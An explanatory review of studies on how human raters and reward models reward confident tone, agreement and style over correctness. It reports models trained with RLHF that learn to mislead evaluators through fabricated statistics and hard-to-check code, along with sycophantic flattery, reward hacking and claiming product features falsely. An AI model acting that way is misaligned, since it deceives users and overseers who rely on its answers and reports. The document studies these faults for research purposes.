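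The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency (here, misrepresenting something in the user's request) lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

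The quality raters may have noticed the factual errors and cared little, or they may have missed them. They quite likely missed them, since nobody had asked them to check facts. Raters who miss errors need help with checking, but if they notice errors and don't care, they need different instructions.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these answers below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But the error group also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make an answer false and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular qualities.

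Looking for particular errors can also change a rater's overall impression. The people who checked for errors also scored quality, and their scores tracked the errors more closely than did the scores of people who rated only quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends collecting ratings on specific dimensions instead of one overall rating. That would help, but the misplaced answers show that a rater's general opinion can affect how they answer even a narrow question about facts.

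### Making answers more or less assertive

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by instructing the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two further instructions asked for simple or complex language. Raters never saw the instructions. A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each of the 1,500 answers was, and the researchers checked 300 answers for errors.

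The table gives the share of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found the fewest in cautious answers and about twice as many in assertive ones. The two groups' error rates differed by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. Whether the language was simple or complex made less difference.

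The researchers' percentages are based on few answers and are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The crowdworkers' percentages are based on about five times as many answers. By a rough calculation, the change in the gap between the two groups is a little over twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence but would benefit from replication. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own labels as useful but not strictly unbiased.

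The instructions told the crowdworkers who looked for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably spent little time doing so. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Difficulty in checking facts can't be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers also overlooked repetition, which readers can notice without outside knowledge. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. A good first impression may have made the crowdworkers read less carefully. However, the evidence involves only about six answers.

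### Which came first, confidence or quality

Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Raters may reward a confident tone, or they may call a response assertive because it is good. For example, a correct and complete recipe reads as though the writer knows how to cook, so raters may call it assertive. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

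The wording of the question makes the reverse explanation more plausible. The third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good. Using separate groups prevents one person's general impression from affecting both scores, but people in both groups can still recognise the same good answer and rate it highly on their own scale.

The hidden instructions came before any rating, so a rater's opinion of an answer can't have caused its instruction. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. Something the instructions changed must therefore have affected the scores, so the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores doesn't come only from people describing good answers as assertive.

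The instructions also changed the content of the answers. Hosking and colleagues print several answers to a question about making sloe gin. Cohere's Command model normally gave a recipe with sloes, sugar and spices. When instructed to be cautious, it wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who marks down the second answer may be responding to the missing sloe gin recipe rather than the caution.

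Refusals also rose from 3.5% of ordinary answers to 24% of cautious ones. The researchers left refusals out of their main comparisons and report that including them made no important difference. Leaving them out creates a smaller problem, though. If models refused mainly on difficult topics, the remaining cautious answers would cover easier topics, which could partly explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

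The cautious answers that remained were also shorter. Raters in this study preferred longer answers until they became repetitive, so length alone could explain some of the low quality scores. Shorter answers also make fewer factual claims, so they have fewer chances to be wrong. The measured effect on quality scores combines tone with length and lost content. The finding that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers is less affected by these problems, because it compares two readings of answers produced with the same instruction.

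### Llama 2 and Command

Hosking and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. They compared average quality and assertiveness for each model under each instruction. At a given level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained its model with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning.

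This is weak evidence about RLHF, and the researchers call it preliminary. Both models had learned from human preferences in some form. They came from different companies, differed fourfold in size and had different training data. Llama 2 also ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe, while Cohere's internal prompt is undisclosed. Most importantly, Llama 2's assertiveness was not measured before RLHF, so these figures don't show how much it changed. The researchers propose repeating the test with equivalent base models.

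Llama 2 didn't always sound confident either. Without a hidden instruction, its answer about sloe gin warned that making it at home might be illegal or dangerous, and the printed extract contains no recipe. With the assertive instruction, its answer was enthusiastic and began a detailed recipe. The researchers note that Llama 2 followed requests about style more strongly than the other models. Its high assertiveness may therefore be partly due to how strongly it followed the instruction to be assertive.

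### Hedges with the content held fixed

A hedge is easier to isolate than a general tone. *One Bias After Another* takes an answer to a factual or mathematical question and adds only an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The study argues that a reward model that can do the task should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

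All five reward models in the study scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Because the content was identical, the hedge must have lowered the score. Hosking and colleagues' experiment could not establish the direction of cause for people.

If people and models hedge more often when they are wrong, hedging is a useful sign of error in the training data, and reward models may have learned to penalize it for that reason. The penalty becomes a problem when a reward model applies it to a correct answer, or rewards a wrong answer for omitting a hedge.

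To correct the bias, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that component from the activations before the model produced its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. So the models already contained some information about their own reliability, which the general bias against hedging had masked. The same method did not work for sycophancy, which suggests that reward models represent agreement in a more complex way.

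Preference data show the same dislike of hedging. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* analyses six widely used datasets by breaking numerical representations of the answers into features that people can describe. Five to ten features per dataset account for much of the predictable preference, and the features it found include a dislike of expressed uncertainty. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. For example, if both answers in nearly every pair sound equally sure, the votes can't show whether raters dislike hedging.

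These are correlations in existing data, so worse content may explain some of the dislike. But raters seem to penalize factual errors less than visible faults. Wu and Aji (*Style Over Substance*, 2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Whether users should want more hedges depends on where the hedges go. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by having people decide whether to accept an AI system's contributions. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the incorrect contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the system placed its own hedges, only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the errors it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct contributions it flagged fell from 87%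 to 49%. None of the differences with the system's own hedges was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. Still, a rater who dislikes a model's hedges may be right if the model hedges in the wrong places.

### Counting confidence

Researchers can measure how assertive an answer is by counting words instead of asking people. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". Its program ignores a match if a negation appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as confident.

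Such a count would miss the sloe gin example. Command's cautious answer expresses ignorance without using any of the listed hedges. Llama 2's ordinary answer uses "may" twice, but to warn about the law and harmful ingredients, not to express doubt about a recipe. Word counts are therefore consistent but narrow, while human ratings capture the general tone but risk a halo effect.

Counts of certainty markers are also hard to compare across languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that expressions of strong certainty made up 80% of GPT-4o's certainty markers in Mandarin and 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% of the markers weakened the claim. These differences broadly match the documented conventions of each language, so the same rate of hedging can sound evasive in one language and normal in another.

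### Agreement with the user

A model can sound more agreeable by sounding less confident, as when it apologises for a correct answer as soon as the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) report that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged in this way.

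To find out whether human preferences encourage such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, authoritative tone and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted the human choices from all the features at once:

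$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when the other features are held fixed. For example, an answer whose only advantage is a feature with a weight of 0.24 has a 56% chance of winning, and an answer with two such advantages has a 62% chance.

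The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritative tone predicted choices better in some of the researchers' checks. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

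Agreement has an advantage in the ranking over features that were entered singly, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate the effects of agreeing with explicit and implied views and reported them as one combined effect. The truthfulness labels came from GPT-4's opinion rather than a fact-check, so if GPT-4 and the rater shared a misconception, the regression treated a false answer as truthful. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found them good, but acknowledge that some errors may remain.

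The definition of agreement was also broad, covering the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and chooses the answer without meat, that answer matches their preferences but isn't sycophantic. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of flattering mistaken beliefs from the effect of giving people what they asked for.

### Which kinds of agreement rose in training

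Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy while optimising answers against preference models. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased. In another run with an older preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. When the researchers used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers instead of doing reinforcement learning, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. All three behaviors were present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

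In a further test, crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly supported a common misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers were not judging replies to their own beliefs, so the test measured whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood more than whether they enjoy agreement.

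The Claude 2 preference model chose the sycophantic answer over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred the correction when an explanation was included, though it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% therefore seems to reflect the missing explanation. The researchers also deliberately gave the sycophantic answers an advantage by selecting each as the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. They wanted to see how raters would handle very convincing false answers.

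Whether agreement scores higher than correction can also vary from question to question. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The test used reward models rather than human raters, although *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that the two favour agreeable answers to a similar degree.

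### Is agreement form or substance?

Researchers can study hedging by changing an answer's wording while keeping its content fixed. They can't do this when an answer agrees with a false claim, because the agreement is part of the content. A model that tells a user the Earth is closest to the Sun in the northern summer is wrong, however politely it phrases the answer. Raters who prefer that answer to a correct one are choosing the worse answer.

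A model can be agreeable in tone without endorsing anything false, for example by thanking the user and acknowledging why a mistake is common before correcting it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a test which scores surface agreement may mistake politeness or admitted uncertainty for acceptance of a false premise. It recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, and changing the user's stated view to see whether the answer follows. Praise for a poem is harder to classify because there may be no correct verdict. But if the verdict changes when the user says they wrote the poem, the model is responding to the user rather than the poem. Excessive flattery can be a serious fault even without a false statement. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for it in April 2025, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

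In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families to see when different kinds of sycophancy appear. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every checkpoint with further training. That training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the habit may not begin with preference optimisation. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

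It is unclear why raters choose agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may like an answer because it sounds supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief and think the answer correct. They conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since those people hold the beliefs in question. Comparing the prompt writers' ratings with those of independent raters on the same answers would test this.

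## Approval rises and correctness does not: the question-answering and programming experiments of 2024

If raters miss errors in confident text, training on their judgments might make a model's mistakes harder to notice without making them rarer. Testing this requires tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work on two such tasks before and after training. They were looking for "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry), their term for when a model gets better at convincing people it is right without being right more often, though nobody designed the training to teach this.

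### Two tasks with known answers

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people, reading without a time limit, had determined each correct answer.

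The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote solutions in Python, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for question answering and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They fine-tuned each model on examples, then trained it with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's earlier judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions.

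The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they observed how evaluators checked programs and designed a reward to imitate them. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

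People did all the final evaluations. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers with the passage in front of them and had three minutes per question. Ten computing students judged programs, had ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which version of the model had written them, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

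Approval here means marking an answer as correct, which is narrower than preferring one answer to another. An evaluator who marks a wrong program as correct has made a mistake, whereas someone comparing two correct answers may have good reason to vote for the clearer one.

### Most of the extra approval went to wrong answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
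|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares mistakes on the same questions. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

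These figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. Let *A* be the approval rate, *E* the share of wrong verdicts, *c* the share of outputs that are correct, and *T* the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve. Wrong outputs that evaluators approve count equally towards *A* and *E*, so they cancel:

$$A - E = c\,(2T - 1)$$

If correctness doesn't change, the gap between approval and evaluator error can change only if evaluators approve correct outputs more or less often. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so evaluators approved correct programs about as often as before, and the increase in approval came from incorrect programs. The result was similar for question answering with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, error rose much more than approval. If half the answers were correct, the approval rate for correct answers must have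 fallen by about 10 points.

The 6.0-point rise in approval could be chance, since the standard error of a difference between two samples of 250 is about 4.5 points. The rise in approval of wrong outputs is less likely to be chance, because it was 18 to 24 points, with a standard error of roughly 7 points based on about 100 wrong outputs per model. Most individual evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, also made more errors after the model was trained.

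The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Confidence in wrong outputs rose too. Readers more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence, while programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence. The programmers' pay scheme makes their figures hard to interpret. A verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. Someone with even odds of being right would expect $5 for claiming 100% confidence and $3 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

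### What changed in the text

Before training, many of the arguments for wrong answers had obvious flaws. One started in favor of option A and ended in favor of B. Others relied on irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, each argument supported one answer throughout, and the fallacies were subtler.

Both the original model and the trained model invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. When asked about funding open-access journals, the original model explained in general terms why publishers might earn more. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with long quotations full of figures, including a gain of $25.8 million a year for Australia, which the researchers describe as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. In other cases, the trained model quoted real sentences from the passage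 that did not support its answer.

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (separately named pieces of code) and more branching paths than the original model's. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The original model's program kept a key step in a separate function, where the evaluator could see the error. The trained model's program used hard-to-follow nested loops and conditions, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's programs also had fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

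A program can count helper functions, branches, quotation marks and figures. It can also compare an answer with its source passage to check whether a quotation appears there. Judging whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion requires a reader who understands both. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to classify such content. Their category of weasel words includes phrases such as "many experts say", which could go on a marker list. A marker list could not identify paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, because it depends on context. For example, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" misleads only if the writer has left out the high risks. People who applied these categories agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

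Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations to identify bad programs. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, though it was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad programs.

Raters or reward models may not have rewarded a style marker even when it changes during training. The programming reward depended only on two test results, so it couldn't have favoured dense code for its appearance. The dense code may have been a by-product of training that still affected the evaluators. Wen and colleagues report that people who could not follow a program relied on tests instead, and the trained model's programs were good at passing simple tests.

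### What a measure of correctness adds

If approval and the number of quotations rise together, the quotations may have swayed raters, or the model may have learned to read the passage more carefully. In many correlational studies of style, researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they lack an independent measure of substance. Measuring correctness alongside approval and stylistic markers narrows the possibilities.

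| Approval | Marker | Correctness | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Raters may be rewarding better answers, and the marker's own effect is unknown |
| Up | Up | Flat | Raters are rewarding something other than correctness, possibly the marker |
| Up | Up | Down | Training is raising approval at the expense of correctness |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Raters are responding to something the marker list misses |
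| Flat | Up or flat | Up | The model has improved and raters have not noticed |

The programming experiment fits the second row, with code complexity as the marker. The arguments about QuALITY passages fit the second row if the list of markers includes quotations and figures, and the fourth if it includes only features such as length and hedges. Because the same data can fit either row, finding no change in an audit's markers doesn't rule out persuasion.

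The correctness figures in the third column must come from outside the ratings, to avoid the halo effect. They must also be precise, because an estimate that could be off by nine points in either direction can look flat while correctness is improving. Even if correctness does stay flat, approval in an ordinary preference vote might rise for good reasons, because correctness is only part of substance.

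### Training on the right answers

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward based on true correctness. The model earned a reward only when it chose the right option for a question or wrote a program that passed all the tests. People then judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, as in the last row of the table. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. On programming, evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. On question answering, they often marked themselves unsure, because the reward had not improved the explanations. Raters can evidently overlook improvements as well as approve mistakes.

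This control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, because the same method did much less harm with a better reward. But it doesn't show which fault in the original rewards was responsible. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to human weaknesses that carried over into the rewards. A later examination of their code found a simpler possible cause for the question-answering task.

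### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage during training. The reward models received only the question, the options and the model's response, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the passage. The policy did receive the passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 87% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

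Accuracy on the two-option questions was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, and guessing would give 50%. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Training can teach a model little except how to argue if the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it.

The critics then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% alongside the reward. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too, although the critics attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. They also counted only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, so a rising reward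 with accuracy stuck near chance would not count, though it resembles the original finding. They ran no human evaluations, so it is unknown whether people would approve more of the new model's wrong answers.

In a reply published with the critique, the original team said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long document either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

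The argument about hurried raters reasonably justifies withholding the passage from the reward model, though the paper should have explained this choice. It justifies shortening the policy's own copy less well, because a deployed model would normally receive the full document it has to answer questions about. The question-answering experiment therefore shows that a model trained this way can mislead people who have the passage in front of them, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF.

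The programming result is stronger than the question-answering one. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Hurried evaluators, small models and hard tasks

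An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, five times what the evaluators had. Time pressure probably affected how many more mistakes they made after the model's training, but it can't be the only cause of the increase, because the time limits were the same before and after. The correct options in QuALITY came from people reading without a time limit, so evaluators with enough time should reach the same answers. Wen and colleagues note that voters on public comparison sites may spend only about a minute on a judgment.

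Raters who are not rushed can also be misled if they lack relevant information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the customer knew more about how the purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then used one of the two assistants to choose products whose features they could not see.

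| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were at first almost equally satisfied with the two assistants, even though one led them to much worse purchases. The study had no untrained assistant, but *Machine Bullshit* compares a model before and after the same kind of training. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards.

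All these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern in a larger, newer model, with an LLM judge in place of people. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each answer was right. Accuracy peaked early at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable indicators of correctness. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so missing text can't be the cause.

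Accuracy held up much better when the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions before the judge decided. They had to limit the critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the training produced another kind of reward hacking, in which the critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured verbosity.

Wen and colleagues also chose tasks on which mistakes are hard to spot. When a rater can easily verify an answer, a wrong one has little chance of approval, however persuasive it is. Their figures therefore don't measure how often approval rises without correctness across everything people ask a chatbot. Many of those requests, such as requests for advice on a difficult conversation, have no answer key for checking correctness.

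## Chatbot Arena: separating style from substance in public votes

Chatbot Arena collects people's judgments of answers to whatever they choose to ask, including requests that have no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the names appear only after the vote, which keeps a model's reputation from affecting the result. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023. The site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, which reported in February 2026 that it had collected more than five million votes.

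### How style control works

The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β. The difference between two models' strengths is the log-odds that the first beats the second (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing). The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

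These strengths reflect everything that affects votes, from accuracy to bullet points. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published that August, noted that such rankings didn't match people's experience of the models, and introduced "style control" to estimate how much of the ranking came from presentation.

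The method counts four features of every answer: its length in tokens, and its headers, bold elements and list elements in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature *f*, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length makes a 20-token gap count for more when the answers are short. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The larger figure makes sense because 20 extra tokens double the length of a 20-token answer but add only 4% to a 500-token one.

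After a further normalisation, the four differences enter the regression as extra terms *z*:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Each γ measures how strongly votes depend on one stylistic feature, and the new β values are the models' strengths after controlling for style. Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach for summaries in 2020, with length as the only feature.

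To see how the regression separates a model's effect on votes from the effect of its style, suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times, and *z* is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| A's answer | Battles | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

The longer answer won 60% of the time whichever model wrote it, so the regression gives A and B equal strength, even though A won 56% of the votes. It gives length a coefficient of 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% chance. The regression can separate the effect of A's ability from the effect of length only because A sometimes wrote the shorter answer.

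### What changed in the 2024 ranking

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and got the following coefficients.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 after length was added to the regression, so most of the apparent advantage of lists arose because they appeared in longer answers. Adding formatting hardly changed the length coefficient.

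The size of these effects depends on the final normalisation, which LMSYS does not specify. If LMSYS divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. An answer one standard deviation ahead on lists would win about 51%.

The regression may also understate the effect of heavy formatting. When one answer has no list elements, the printed formula gives a difference of 1 whether the other has one bullet point or twenty.

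The next table shows how some models' ranks changed under each type of control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and both Claude models rose. In a separate ranking for difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place into a tie for first.

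Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and two when it controlled only for length, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. How far a model moves depends on the coefficient and on how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. Controlling for length will barely move a model whose answers are of average length, even if voters strongly prefer long answers.

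Changes in rank can also exaggerate small changes in score. Several of these models shared sixth place because the votes could not clearly separate them. Arena now gives each model its own rank, along with the range of ranks consistent with the uncertainty in the scores.

### Cheerful answers

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model read each chat and rated the tone of the chatbot's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

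| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | |
| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold | 0.014 | |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

A very positive tone still predicted votes after controlling for length and formatting, though less strongly. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone.

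This table doesn't show that length matters eight times as much as a very positive tone, because length varies continuously, while an answer either has a given tone or doesn't. If the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, a rare tone would get a small coefficient even if it strongly influenced votes whenever it appeared. For example, if exactly one of the two answers has that tone in 4% of battles, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and the tone's full effect is five times its coefficient.

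The raw results suggest that the coefficients need some such conversion. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, but the coefficients for the two tones, taken as plain log-odds, would predict only 51%. Some of the gap may also come from differences in length or model strength, because the 64% isn't adjusted for anything.

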